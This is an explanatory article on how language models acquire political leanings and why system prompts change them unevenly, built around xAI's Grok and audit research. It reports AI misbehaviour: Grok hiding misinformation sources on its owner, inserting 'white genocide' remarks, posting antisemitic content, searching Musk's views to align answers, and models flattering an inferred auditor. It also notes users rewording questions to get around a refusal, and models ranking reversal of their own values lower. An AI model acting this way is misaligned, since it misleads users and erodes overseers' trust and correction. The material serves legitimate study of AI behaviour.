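# Why system prompts struggle to change a language model's political leanings

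## How a chatbot acquires political leanings and what a system prompt can change

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trains the chatbot Grok, runs it, and writes the hidden instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. In July 2025 Musk said he was "working on fixing" Grok's tendency to be too "woke", but by 11 July, according to a New York Times analysis that FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes, the company's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions of an ideology survey and to the left on about a third. Musk controlled the company, the training and the instructions, and still did not get the answers he wanted.

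Developers call those hidden instructions the system prompt. How much a system prompt can change a model's political leaning depends on where the leaning is located in the model and how the model acquired it.

### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a large body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" because it has only learned to continue text.

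A model can acquire a political leaning at this stage without anyone choosing one for it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a political slant. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.7 to 2.6 times. The true ratio may be higher, because the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

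Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. About a thousand pairs can be enough to teach it to answer all kinds of questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

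Political judgement enters post-training quite openly, because somebody has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion, when the model should decline, and how it should treat a user who disagrees with it. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec" and Anthropic publishes a "constitution", but annotators also use their own judgement when they apply such rules. The training examples can also be slanted. Ceron and colleagues could examine the post-training data of only one model. In its instruction-tuning set, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, although political material was scarcer there than in the pretraining text.

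Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or post-training matters more. Ceron and colleagues found that the same model already leaned in its final direction after pretraining alone. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven pretrained models with their finished chat versions on invented disputes between pairs of countries. Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

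These results conflict less than they seem to, because Bladon and Bent measured sympathy for countries rather than left-right leanings. They also concede that a neutral score may mean only that their test missed a leaning the pretrained model had. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) did measure left-right leanings in *Only a Little to the Left*, and found instruction-tuned models generally further left than pretrained ones. Most likely, pretraining often gives a model a leaning that post-training makes stronger and more consistent, though post-training can evidently add leanings of its own. Either way, the leaning ends up in the weights as a disposition, a tendency the model shows without any special instructions.

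### What a system prompt is

A system prompt is text that the developer or operator places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The model processes it together with the user's message as one continuous text and predicts what comes next. The prompt does not change the model's weights, so if the developer deletes it, the model behaves as it did before.

Much of a real system prompt covers practical details. The Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), for example, gives the model its name, lists its tools for analysing posts on X, and explains what each subscription includes. One line is directly about politics. It allows Grok to ignore a user's attempt to force a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Another line, apparently meant for questions about Grok itself, instructs it to trust its own "knowledge and values",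 which in effect leaves its answers to those questions dependent on what it learned in training.

A directive is a prompt line that sets a rule of conduct without stating a position. In July 2025, according to PolitiFact, xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". That line doesn't specify what Grok should answer about abortion or the minimum wage. A persona prompt is far more explicit, because it describes a character and its beliefs and instructs the model to answer as that character. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) found that persona prompts explained most of the variation in seven models' political answers. System prompts can therefore change a model's political answers, so a general failure of system prompts doesn't explain xAI's trouble.

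Developers also add classifiers that block some requests and filters that alter some answers, and Timoneda points out that an outsider usually cannot tell which layer produced a given reply. Many audits avoid part of this problem by using the API, the developer interface to a model, which usually lacks the consumer product's system prompt. These audits record the baseline, meaning the model's answers when no steering is applied. Someone using Grok on X may see different answers.

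### How researchers measure a leaning

The most familiar tool for measuring a model's political leanings is the forced-choice test, a questionnaire on which the model must choose from a fixed set of answers to each question. The Political Compass, a public web quiz, has 62 statements with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic left to right and one for social libertarian to authoritarian. Its owners keep the scoring secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and examining the resulting scores.

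They found that only 18 of the quiz's statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores more than four points towards the authoritarian end, even though its answers don't depend on the statements. Random guessing scores in the exact centre on average, so the smallest model in their study, a version of Google's Gemma 3, looked like a moderate because it answered at chance level. Changing the language of the test often shifted even capable models' scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Faulborn and colleagues add that the quiz is not a scientific instrument (one item is about astrology) and that it exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, compared with items from the World Values Survey.

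Questions from established opinion surveys have an advantage because survey designers have tested them on people and researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real voters. But the answers still depend on wording. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models.

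Who is asking matters even more. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 strongly partisan questions from Pew Research Center surveys. By default, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. When the question began with "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to 14–43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat moved the answers much less, partly because they had little room left to move in that direction. The same thing happened on the Political Compass, so this is a problem for questionnaires in general. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that a bare questionnaire already suggests the asker is an academic who expects left-leaning answers. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the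 time.

Free-text answers are closer to ordinary use, but they need a judge to score them, usually another language model. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models reply to politicians' posts and checked the judge against human readers. The judge was right on 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments on a quoted post. That error rate could hide a small shift between two versions of a prompt, and 35 cases is too few to estimate that rate precisely.

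Answers that take no side are also difficult to score. Timoneda counts them as refusals and reports them as a result, while many audits would drop them or score them as neutral. This choice can considerably change an audit's findings. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the model stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but continued to accommodate conservative ones, and Timoneda argues that an average score would miss this change.

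### Where most models stand by default

Despite these faults, the audits mostly agree that models lean left. Bućan and colleagues cite an audit of 26 models that put 96.3% of placements in the libertarian-left quarter of the map. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found five models left of centre on economics in English, Spanish and French. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' votes with those of real legislators and found the models left-leaning or centrist. Grok is sometimes an exception. In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned clearly left, while Grok averaged slightly right of centre, but its scores varied so much that the difference from centre was not statistically significant.

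### Four outcomes that people call resistance

When an owner complains that a chatbot resists correction, the complaint can refer to quite different events.

An owner who asks a chatbot for neutrality may well get milder answers that still lean the same way. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma 3 model to answer as a centrist, the share of economic items on which it chose a "strongly" option fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of its answers that pointed left only fell from 71% to 64%.

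In other cases, a model's answers shift only on some topics, as Grok's did in July 2025. Debevc and colleagues found a clearer example when they asked models to adopt a persona that was both left-wing and authoritarian. The models' economic answers moved left as requested, but slightly under half of their social answers were authoritarian, which is about chance level. The models almost never refused outright, so they were answering the questions but often not as the persona would.

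A model may also change its answers only temporarily, for instance by playing a conservative for several exchanges and then gradually returning to its usual tone. A questionnaire that puts each item in a fresh conversation cannot detect this. Debevc and colleagues cite recent evidence that models' adherence to a persona changes with the length of the output and the format of the exchange.

Finally, a system prompt can move the answers too far. After Grok produced hate speech in July 2025, xAI traced the behaviour to particular prompt lines. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to the company statement reproduced in Willison (2025). "Resistance" is an odd word for this, since the prompt had a large effect, but the owner still did not get the answers he asked for. Any explanation of the Grok case has to cover this failure too.

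### Statement and belief

Whether a language model believes anything is a hard philosophical question, but the experiments do not need to settle it. They can use a working definition in which a model believes what it relies on across many contexts. If a model says "taxes on the rich are too low" only when asked in one particular form, that is just a statement, but the view counts as a belief if it also shapes the model's questionnaire answers, its summary of a budget and its advice to a small business.

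Most of a model's repeated answers are shallow, meaning that they don't persist when the question is put in a different setting. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models thousands of questions with many acceptable answers, then placed each question in 30 everyday scenarios. When asked for a random popular butterfly, one model always named the monarch, and it still did so in 93% of the scenarios. When asked for a random number, it said 42 in 73% of trials but in only 13% of the scenarios. Across four models, about a quarter of the strong preferences survived the change of setting. These deep preferences were more likely to match the pretrained model's favourite answer. They were also harder to remove by prompting, which reduced them by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for shallow ones, though part of that gap may reflect that shallow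 preferences were about three times as common to begin with. These examples are not political, so the results may not apply to political leanings.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models landed to the left of the parliament's centre on a Swiss policy questionnaire. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote. Most agreed best with parties of the centre and centre-right, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. The comparison included only eight models, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence by itself, but the shift towards the centre was significant. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks more like caution about change than ideology.

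A prompt that changes a model's answers on a questionnaire may not change what the model relies on elsewhere, and a left-leaning score does not establish that the model held a left-wing belief. There are three possible explanations for the resistance to prompting. One is that the model has stable values, formed in training, that persist despite conflicting instructions. Another is that the model repeats its training data, so even when told to distrust the media or be neutral, it still draws its answers from the same text. The third is that a system prompt is a weak tool, too vague or too easily outweighed by the rest of the conversation to control political answers reliably, whatever the weights contain.

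## What xAI changed in Grok and what happened

Grok is a useful case for comparing these explanations because much of its history is public. Musk usually used X to complain about its answers, users posted screenshots of them, and from May 2025 xAI published many of its system prompts. But xAI never explained how it responded to the earliest complaints, and in one especially strange incident, it admitted that the prompt had been changed but didn't give the wording.

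### December 2023: the first "too woke" complaints

xAI opened Grok to paying subscribers of X on 8 December 2023. Musk had promised an unfiltered alternative to ChatGPT, and within two weeks conservatives were complaining that it gave liberal answers. Oremus, in *Elon Musk promised an anti-'woke' chatbot. It's not going as planned*, a Washington Post report from that month, describes the replies that annoyed them. When a user asked whether trans women are real women, Grok answered "yes". When another asked why vaccines cause autism, it answered that they don't. It also endorsed diversity programmes, which Musk had dismissed as "propaganda". The Post ran its own tests and got the same responses.

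The complaints covered two kinds of answer. The worth of diversity programmes is partly a question of values, so a company can reasonably want its chatbot to answer differently or stay out of it. But the vaccine answer is correct, and xAI could not have used a prompt to remove it without breaking Musk's promise of a "maximum truth-seeking AI".

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who studies AI bias, gave Grok some of the political orientation tests he had earlier given ChatGPT. Grok's results were broadly similar to ChatGPT's, left-leaning and libertarian. According to Business Insider, Grok appeared further left than ChatGPT on one chart that circulated on X. Musk replied that the chart exaggerated the situation but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Rozado agreed that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did.

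Musk blamed Grok's training on the internet, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience* reports that the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who had complained that Grok was nearly as woke as ChatGPT, blamed academic writing in particular. Rozado also thought that the two chatbots had probably learned from similar text. So from the start, all three attributed the problem to the training data, which a system prompt cannot change.

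Musk and X did not tell the Post what the "immediate action" was. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) mentions a leaked Grok prompt with the instruction to "avoid any answers that are woke", but gives no date for the prompt, so Grok's answers before and after it can't be compared. Whatever xAI did, Musk was still dissatisfied a year and a half later, when, according to Musk Watch, he called Grok's responses "embarrassing" and promised his followers another fix.

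### February 2025: lines about Musk and Trump

The next complaints came shortly after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, when users shared screenshots in which it said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said that the company had patched it, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

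The patch was probably the prompt line that Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok Grok*, noticed on 21 February, which was absent the day before. It blocked the exact question that was spreading online, but users could get around it by slightly rewording the question. Sometimes a little pressure was enough to get past the refusal even with the original wording.

Then users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

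While the line was in place, Grok left Musk and Trump out of its answers about prominent spreaders of misinformation. After xAI removed the line, Fortune asked Grok the question again, and it replied that "Elon Musk amplifies disinformation" but was "not the top dog".

Mowshowitz thought that patching individual answers would never get xAI very far, because Grok portrayed Musk and Trump as factually unreliable in everything it wrote about them. He was confident that xAI could make Grok less "woke" by changing its training, but much less confident that it could give Grok live news and also keep it from drawing conclusions that the news strongly supported.

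### May 2025: "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering questions on all sorts of subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are the victims of a racially targeted campaign of killing. This went on for several hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives examples collected by Wired, in which users who asked about the renaming of a streaming service, cuts to Medicaid or a baseball player's salary got a discussion of South African farm murders.

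xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company did not name the person. There had been no public complaint about Grok's answers on South Africa, though Musk, who grew up there, often posted about violence against its white population.

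Grok's replies were odd if someone with such views ordered the change. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes at length the reply about the baseball player. The reply called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that the group AfriForum reports high murder rates among farmers. It then added that South African courts and officials had called the narrative "imagined", and that farm attacks were part of general crime affecting all races. The new line had almost completely changed the subject of the conversation, but the reply leaned, if anything, against the claim.

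Grok may have been resisting an instruction, but that depends on what the instruction was. The only version anyone has produced came from Grok itself, which gave it to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci. Platformer warns against trusting it, since chatbots often invent such things. If the instruction was to accept the claim, Grok kept part of its usual answer anyway. If the instruction was only to bring up the controversy, Grok followed it, and the mistake was that it did so in conversations about baseball.

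Outside experts had also considered causes other than the prompt. Riedl told 404 Media (*Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*) that models can act unpredictably when hidden instructions conflict with other instructions, but that a fault in fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, might also explain the behaviour. xAI's own statement supports the prompt explanation, as does the timing, since the behaviour stopped within hours.

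After the incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Publishing the prompts let people outside xAI test later versions.

### June and July 2025: the media and political incorrectness

In June an X user complained that Grok was too progressive, citing its claim that right-wing political violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that claim. Musk answered that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He also asked X users for material to retrain the model on, but xAI gave Grok a new system prompt first.

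On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that people should notice a difference (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Over that weekend, xAI added the line telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and another telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Most accounts date the change to 6 July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates it a day later and notes that a prompt from two months before had already warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authorities and media. So xAI had tried a milder version of the media line before Musk complained about legacy media, and it evidently hadn't been enough.

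The new lines seemed to work quickly. One user reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental", cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and recommended "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative programme for government. This is weak evidence for a general shift, since people post the answers that surprise or annoy them. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI capabilities and dangers, told Fortune that Grok had always leaned further right than other chatbots and that the new prompt was more aggressive than the old one. His claim that Grok had always leaned further right is hard to reconcile with Rozado's results from 2023, although xAI had since replaced the model.

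On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages, and xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" line from the bot on X.

Musk continued to intervene over single answers, and on one specific question he got the answer he wanted overnight. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and according to New England Public Media (2025) the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's regular themes.

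### The New York Times test

In early September 2025, The New York Times published a more systematic test. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with xAI's successive system prompts to recreate how Grok had behaved on different dates, and analysed thousands of answers.

The table combines the prompt history above with details from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* and heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

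| Version | State of the prompt | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream media | Would not say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Assume media viewpoints are biased; do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| 8 July, after the antisemitic posts | "Politically incorrect" line withdrawn | A sharp move to the left overall; "potentially infinite" genders |
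| 11 July | Be more independent; do not "blindly trust" sources such as mainstream media | Further right on more than half the questions, further left on about a third; only two genders |

On 15 July xAI changed course once more and brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right mostly on government and the economy, and left mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Reports of the test differ on the social issues. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on them, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that these answers stayed on the left. But the Times, as quoted by FlowingData, wrote that they "had moved to the left". heise also reports a move to the left, and adds that the gap between Grok's answers on different subjects had grown.

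Grok's answers on social issues moved, so the prompts probably did affect them, but in a direction Musk didn't want. Had the answers stayed the same, the prompts would have seemed too weak to affect them. One possible reason for the shift is that an instruction to think independently doesn't specify a position, and on abortion the model may choose a liberal one, though the test can't confirm this.

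The number of answers that moved each way is, on its own, poor evidence of an overall shift to the right. Suppose that 22 answers moved right, 14 moved left and five stayed put, which fits the published description. If each answer that moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four. In this tally, a slight softening also counts the same as a complete reversal. The division by subject is better evidence of a real change, because random movement would not put the economic questions mostly on one side and the social questions mostly on the other.

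The changes in early July are more striking. Withdrawing the "politically incorrect" line was apparently enough to produce the sharp move to the left, and three days later a new prompt had reversed it. Grok's answer on the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" to two, and it now dismissed the earlier idea as "subjective fluff". Gender is a social issue, so a prompt could change at least some of Grok's answers on social issues. The 11 July wording on the media was also milder than that of 6 July, yet according to The Decoder the move to the right accelerated. The forcefulness of a line therefore seems to be a poor guide to how far it will shift the answers.

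Grok's two answers about political violence could both be true. Its June reply on X was about which side's violence killed more people, and its July answer was about which side was involved in more incidents. Musk got an answer with a different emphasis, but a reader who saw only the two headlines would think Grok had reversed itself on a single fact.

The Times also put its questions to "Unprompted Grok", The Decoder's name for a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. This version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Those chatbots lean left themselves, so the answers were neutral only by comparison, but the prompt evidently made a noticeable difference. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. That seems right for the slant as a whole, but such choices hardly explain the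 third of answers that moved the other way.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and that it produces answers critical of Musk and his positions every day.

### What replaying old prompts isolates

Screenshots from X are hard to compare because the user's wording, the surrounding thread, the day's news and the model itself may all differ between them. Replaying old system prompts removes most of these differences. The reporters asked the same questions under each prompt and repeated the runs to average out the randomness in individual answers. If they also used one model throughout, any remaining difference between the May and July versions came from the text of the prompt.

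The prompt xAI published for early July may have been incomplete. xAI partly blamed the antisemitic posts on a line about offending the politically correct, but Willison could not find that line anywhere in the history of the company's published prompts. xAI updated the public collection by hand, so a line could be in use on X without appearing in the collection. Anyone who reruns the published prompt may be leaving out one of the lines that most changed Grok's behaviour that week, and would then underestimate the real prompt's effect.

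A replay through the API also leaves out the rest of the product. On X, Grok answers in the middle of threads, often angry ones, and can draw on recent posts. Its answers about political violence suggest that this makes a difference. Given the May prompt, the API version declined to answer for lack of neutral statistics. In June, when that prompt was apparently still in use, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence tends to be more deadly. The two questions were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but someone relying on the replay alone would not have predicted the reply that angered Musk.

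The method also can't capture the effect of changes to the model. xAI introduced Grok 4 on 9 July, between two of the prompts in the test. If the reporters ran both prompts on the same model, the difference in results shows how the prompts affected that model, but not how the new weights changed the answers Grok users got that week. And because xAI usually changed several lines at once, the test compares only whole versions of the prompt. To find out which line moved the economic answers, someone would have to add and remove the lines one at a time.

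Another problem is that a model answers a bare survey question partly according to who seems to be asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel's experiments showed. A prompt that tells Grok to distrust the media might change both how Grok interprets the evidence and what answer it infers the asker wants. The replay would record both effects as a change in Grok's politics.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok's displayed reasoning began with a statement that it had no personal opinions. Grok then searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, on the grounds that his stance "could provide context, given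 his influence", and answered "Israel".

Willison doubted the obvious explanation, that Grok had a secret instruction to follow Musk. Grok printed its system prompt for anyone who asked, and the prompt contained nothing about consulting Musk. The instructions for its search tool did not mention him either. The closest instruction told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question was controversial. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it searched for Musk's opinion when someone asked for its own.

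The behaviour was erratic. When another user asked the same question, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it ignored the request for a one-word answer, ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides. AFP found that Grok consulted Musk's posts on some questions but didn't cite him on most. On the New York mayoral election, it looked at polls first and then at Musk's posts, and wrote that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), users also found Grok searching for Musk's views on abortion and immigration. A question about the best type of mango did not trigger such a search.

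xAI soon confirmed most of Willison's guess. By 13 July a developer's comment in the prompt stated that taking preferences from the public remarks of Grok's developers was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The comment added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later the company explained that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinion and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to "align itself with the company". The new prompt line, which Willison (2025) quotes in full, required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and ruled out the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok".

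xAI included past Grok for good reason. Grok had been searching an internet full of posts by and about itself, and the company blamed one such search for a second fault. When users asked Grok for its surname, it found a viral meme about the antisemitic posts and gave the name from the meme. So xAI also told it not to search the web or X for questions about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked". *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces excerpts from a single week of edits to the "Ask Grok" prompt, among them the line about independent analysis, as an example of how fast a company can rewrite a prompt when a model does not behave as it or its users want.

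This episode is the clearest case in the Grok record of a political behaviour that no one had written into the prompt. It came from the model's training in combination with a search tool, and it made some answers depend on Musk's views while xAI's written instructions called for a range of sources. xAI's remark about the underlying model suggests that the company regarded the new prompt line as a stopgap. The episode also shows that Grok's answers can be a poor guide to its instructions, since most people who saw the Israel answer would have assumed that xAI's leadership had ordered it.

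### After July 2025

Less is publicly documented after that summer. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* later reported that Grok was ranking Musk above everyone at almost everything. It rated him a better role model than Jesus and a better choice than Peyton Manning in the 1998 American football draft. The outlet wrote that someone had "seemingly" reprogrammed Grok to do this. That may be right, but Grok 4 had already deferred to Musk without any instruction, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether someone added a new line to the prompt or the July patch had failed to remove an existing habit.

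xAI's published prompts are less help for this period. Around May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks software projects, listed the last change to the company's public collection as six months old. xAI may have left its prompts alone from late 2025 onwards, which would be out of character, or it may have stopped publishing the changes. In either case an outsider can no longer do what the Times did and match each shift in Grok's answers to a dated prompt.

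The models have changed as well. Timoneda found a difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion. xAI may have intended it, or it may be a side effect of other training decisions, and outsiders cannot tell which. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so nobody can rerun the early July 2025 prompts on the model that used them.

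## The view that the model has stable values of its own

xAI's prompt of 11 July 2025 told Grok to be more independent, and Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination stayed on the left or moved further left. Perhaps Grok simply did what the prompt asked. On this view, training had left Grok with political preferences that hold together across questions, and a model with such preferences will fall back on them when someone tells it to think for itself. If a prompt contradicts them, it meets something like a commitment. The model may go along on subjects where its preferences are weak and keep its usual position where they are strong, which would look a lot like the patchy results xAI kept getting.

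People who hold this view need more evidence than a steady left-leaning score, because a model could produce that score out of habit. They don't have to believe that Grok is conscious or cares about the minimum wage.

### What a disposition must do to count as a value

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on European party politics, distinguishes a political bias from a political worldview. A model has a bias if it favours a particular policy however the question is worded. If a paraphrase reverses its answer, the model was only reacting to the wording. To have a worldview, it must also be consistent across policies, either within a broad issue such as migration or in its left-right leaning across issues.

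A model could pass both tests by reciting a party programme, so showing that it holds a value takes two more tests. The preference should persist when someone argues against it, and it should affect the model's choices as well as the opinions it states.

Ceron and colleagues applied the tests of wording and coherence to six models, using statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. They paraphrased each statement, negated it, reversed its meaning without a negation, and swapped the order of the answer labels. They sampled 30 responses to every prompt. They counted a stance only if it stayed consistent across all these changes and samples, and larger models' stances did so more often.

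Among the stances that survived, the larger models favoured environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order. They had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy. Many voters want both generous welfare and strict policing, so that combination doesn't count against the view. The lack of a consistent position on migration is harder to reconcile with it. However, these models were fairly weak by today's standards (the best known was GPT-3.5), and the trend with size suggests that later ones would be more consistent.

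### Computing coherence from pairwise choices

The most ambitious case for stable values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to the United States introducing a carbon tax. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer. They always presented each pair in both orders and generally repeated each question ten times, so the result for each pair was the proportion of times the model chose one outcome over the other.

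One sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as preferring a carbon tax to a border wall, a border wall to a tax cut, and a tax cut to a carbon tax. No ranking can fit all three answers. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three policies. For the largest models in the study, the rate was below 1%.

The next step is to put all the outcomes on one scale. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a utility, meaning a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because answers vary from one sample to the next, each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

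P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If the carbon tax has a mean one point above the border wall's, and both have a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose the carbon tax about 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices, and the researchers check them against choices they left out of the fit. If one scale predicts those choices well, the preferences are coherent. The accuracy of the predictions rose steadily with the size of the model.

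This is better evidence than a questionnaire score. Presumably hardly anyone has written down whether they would rather have a kayak or avoid a government shutdown, so a model that only repeated opinions would have little to repeat. The rankings in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the question within pages of software code. On 150 proposals for US policy, most models had similar preferences, in line with the left lean that other audits report.

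To measure how committed models are to their values, Mazeika and colleagues asked them to rank possible outcomes, including futures in which the model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rank severe reversals lower. The researchers add that this does not show present models actively resisting changes to their values. That caution seems right, because choosing "B" in a question about a hypothetical future is very different from disregarding a system prompt.

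The same paper also has a result that counts against the view. To compare models with politicians, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B simulate the politicians with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden". The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. A one-sentence prompt was enough to get very different preferences from the same weights. Coherence therefore describes the answers a model gives under a particular prompt, and is little evidence of how hard those answers are to replace. A defender of the view can fairly reply that an actor who plays Trump keeps his own values, but a company that wanted conservative answers would have been satisfied with acted ones.

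### Stances under argument

A more direct test is to try to change a model's answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, mostly in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe, using five prompting strategies: a direct question, the question with an argument against the model's first answer, the question with arguments for both sides, the question with its framing reversed, and the question translated into a language of the region concerned. Each strategy had three paraphrases, and the majority answer counted as the model's stance.

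The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini was the most persistent model, changing its stance on only five of the 24 issues, while Mistral 7B changed on 19. An opposing argument changed Grok-3-mini's stance on only one issue.

This result supports the view less than it seems to, although it concerns the right family of models, because many of the issues were easy to be stable on. All nine models agreed, for example, on whether women should have the same rights as men and whether the kafala system, which ties migrant workers in the Gulf to their employers, is abusive. The five issues on which Grok-3-mini changed its stance were more contestable: children's right to make decisions for themselves, religion in politics, the Palestinians' claim to their land, humanitarian intervention, and Kashmir. On four of the five, reversing the framing of the question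 was enough to change the stance. So Grok-3-mini did well under pressure but less well when the wording changed, which ought to be the easier test.

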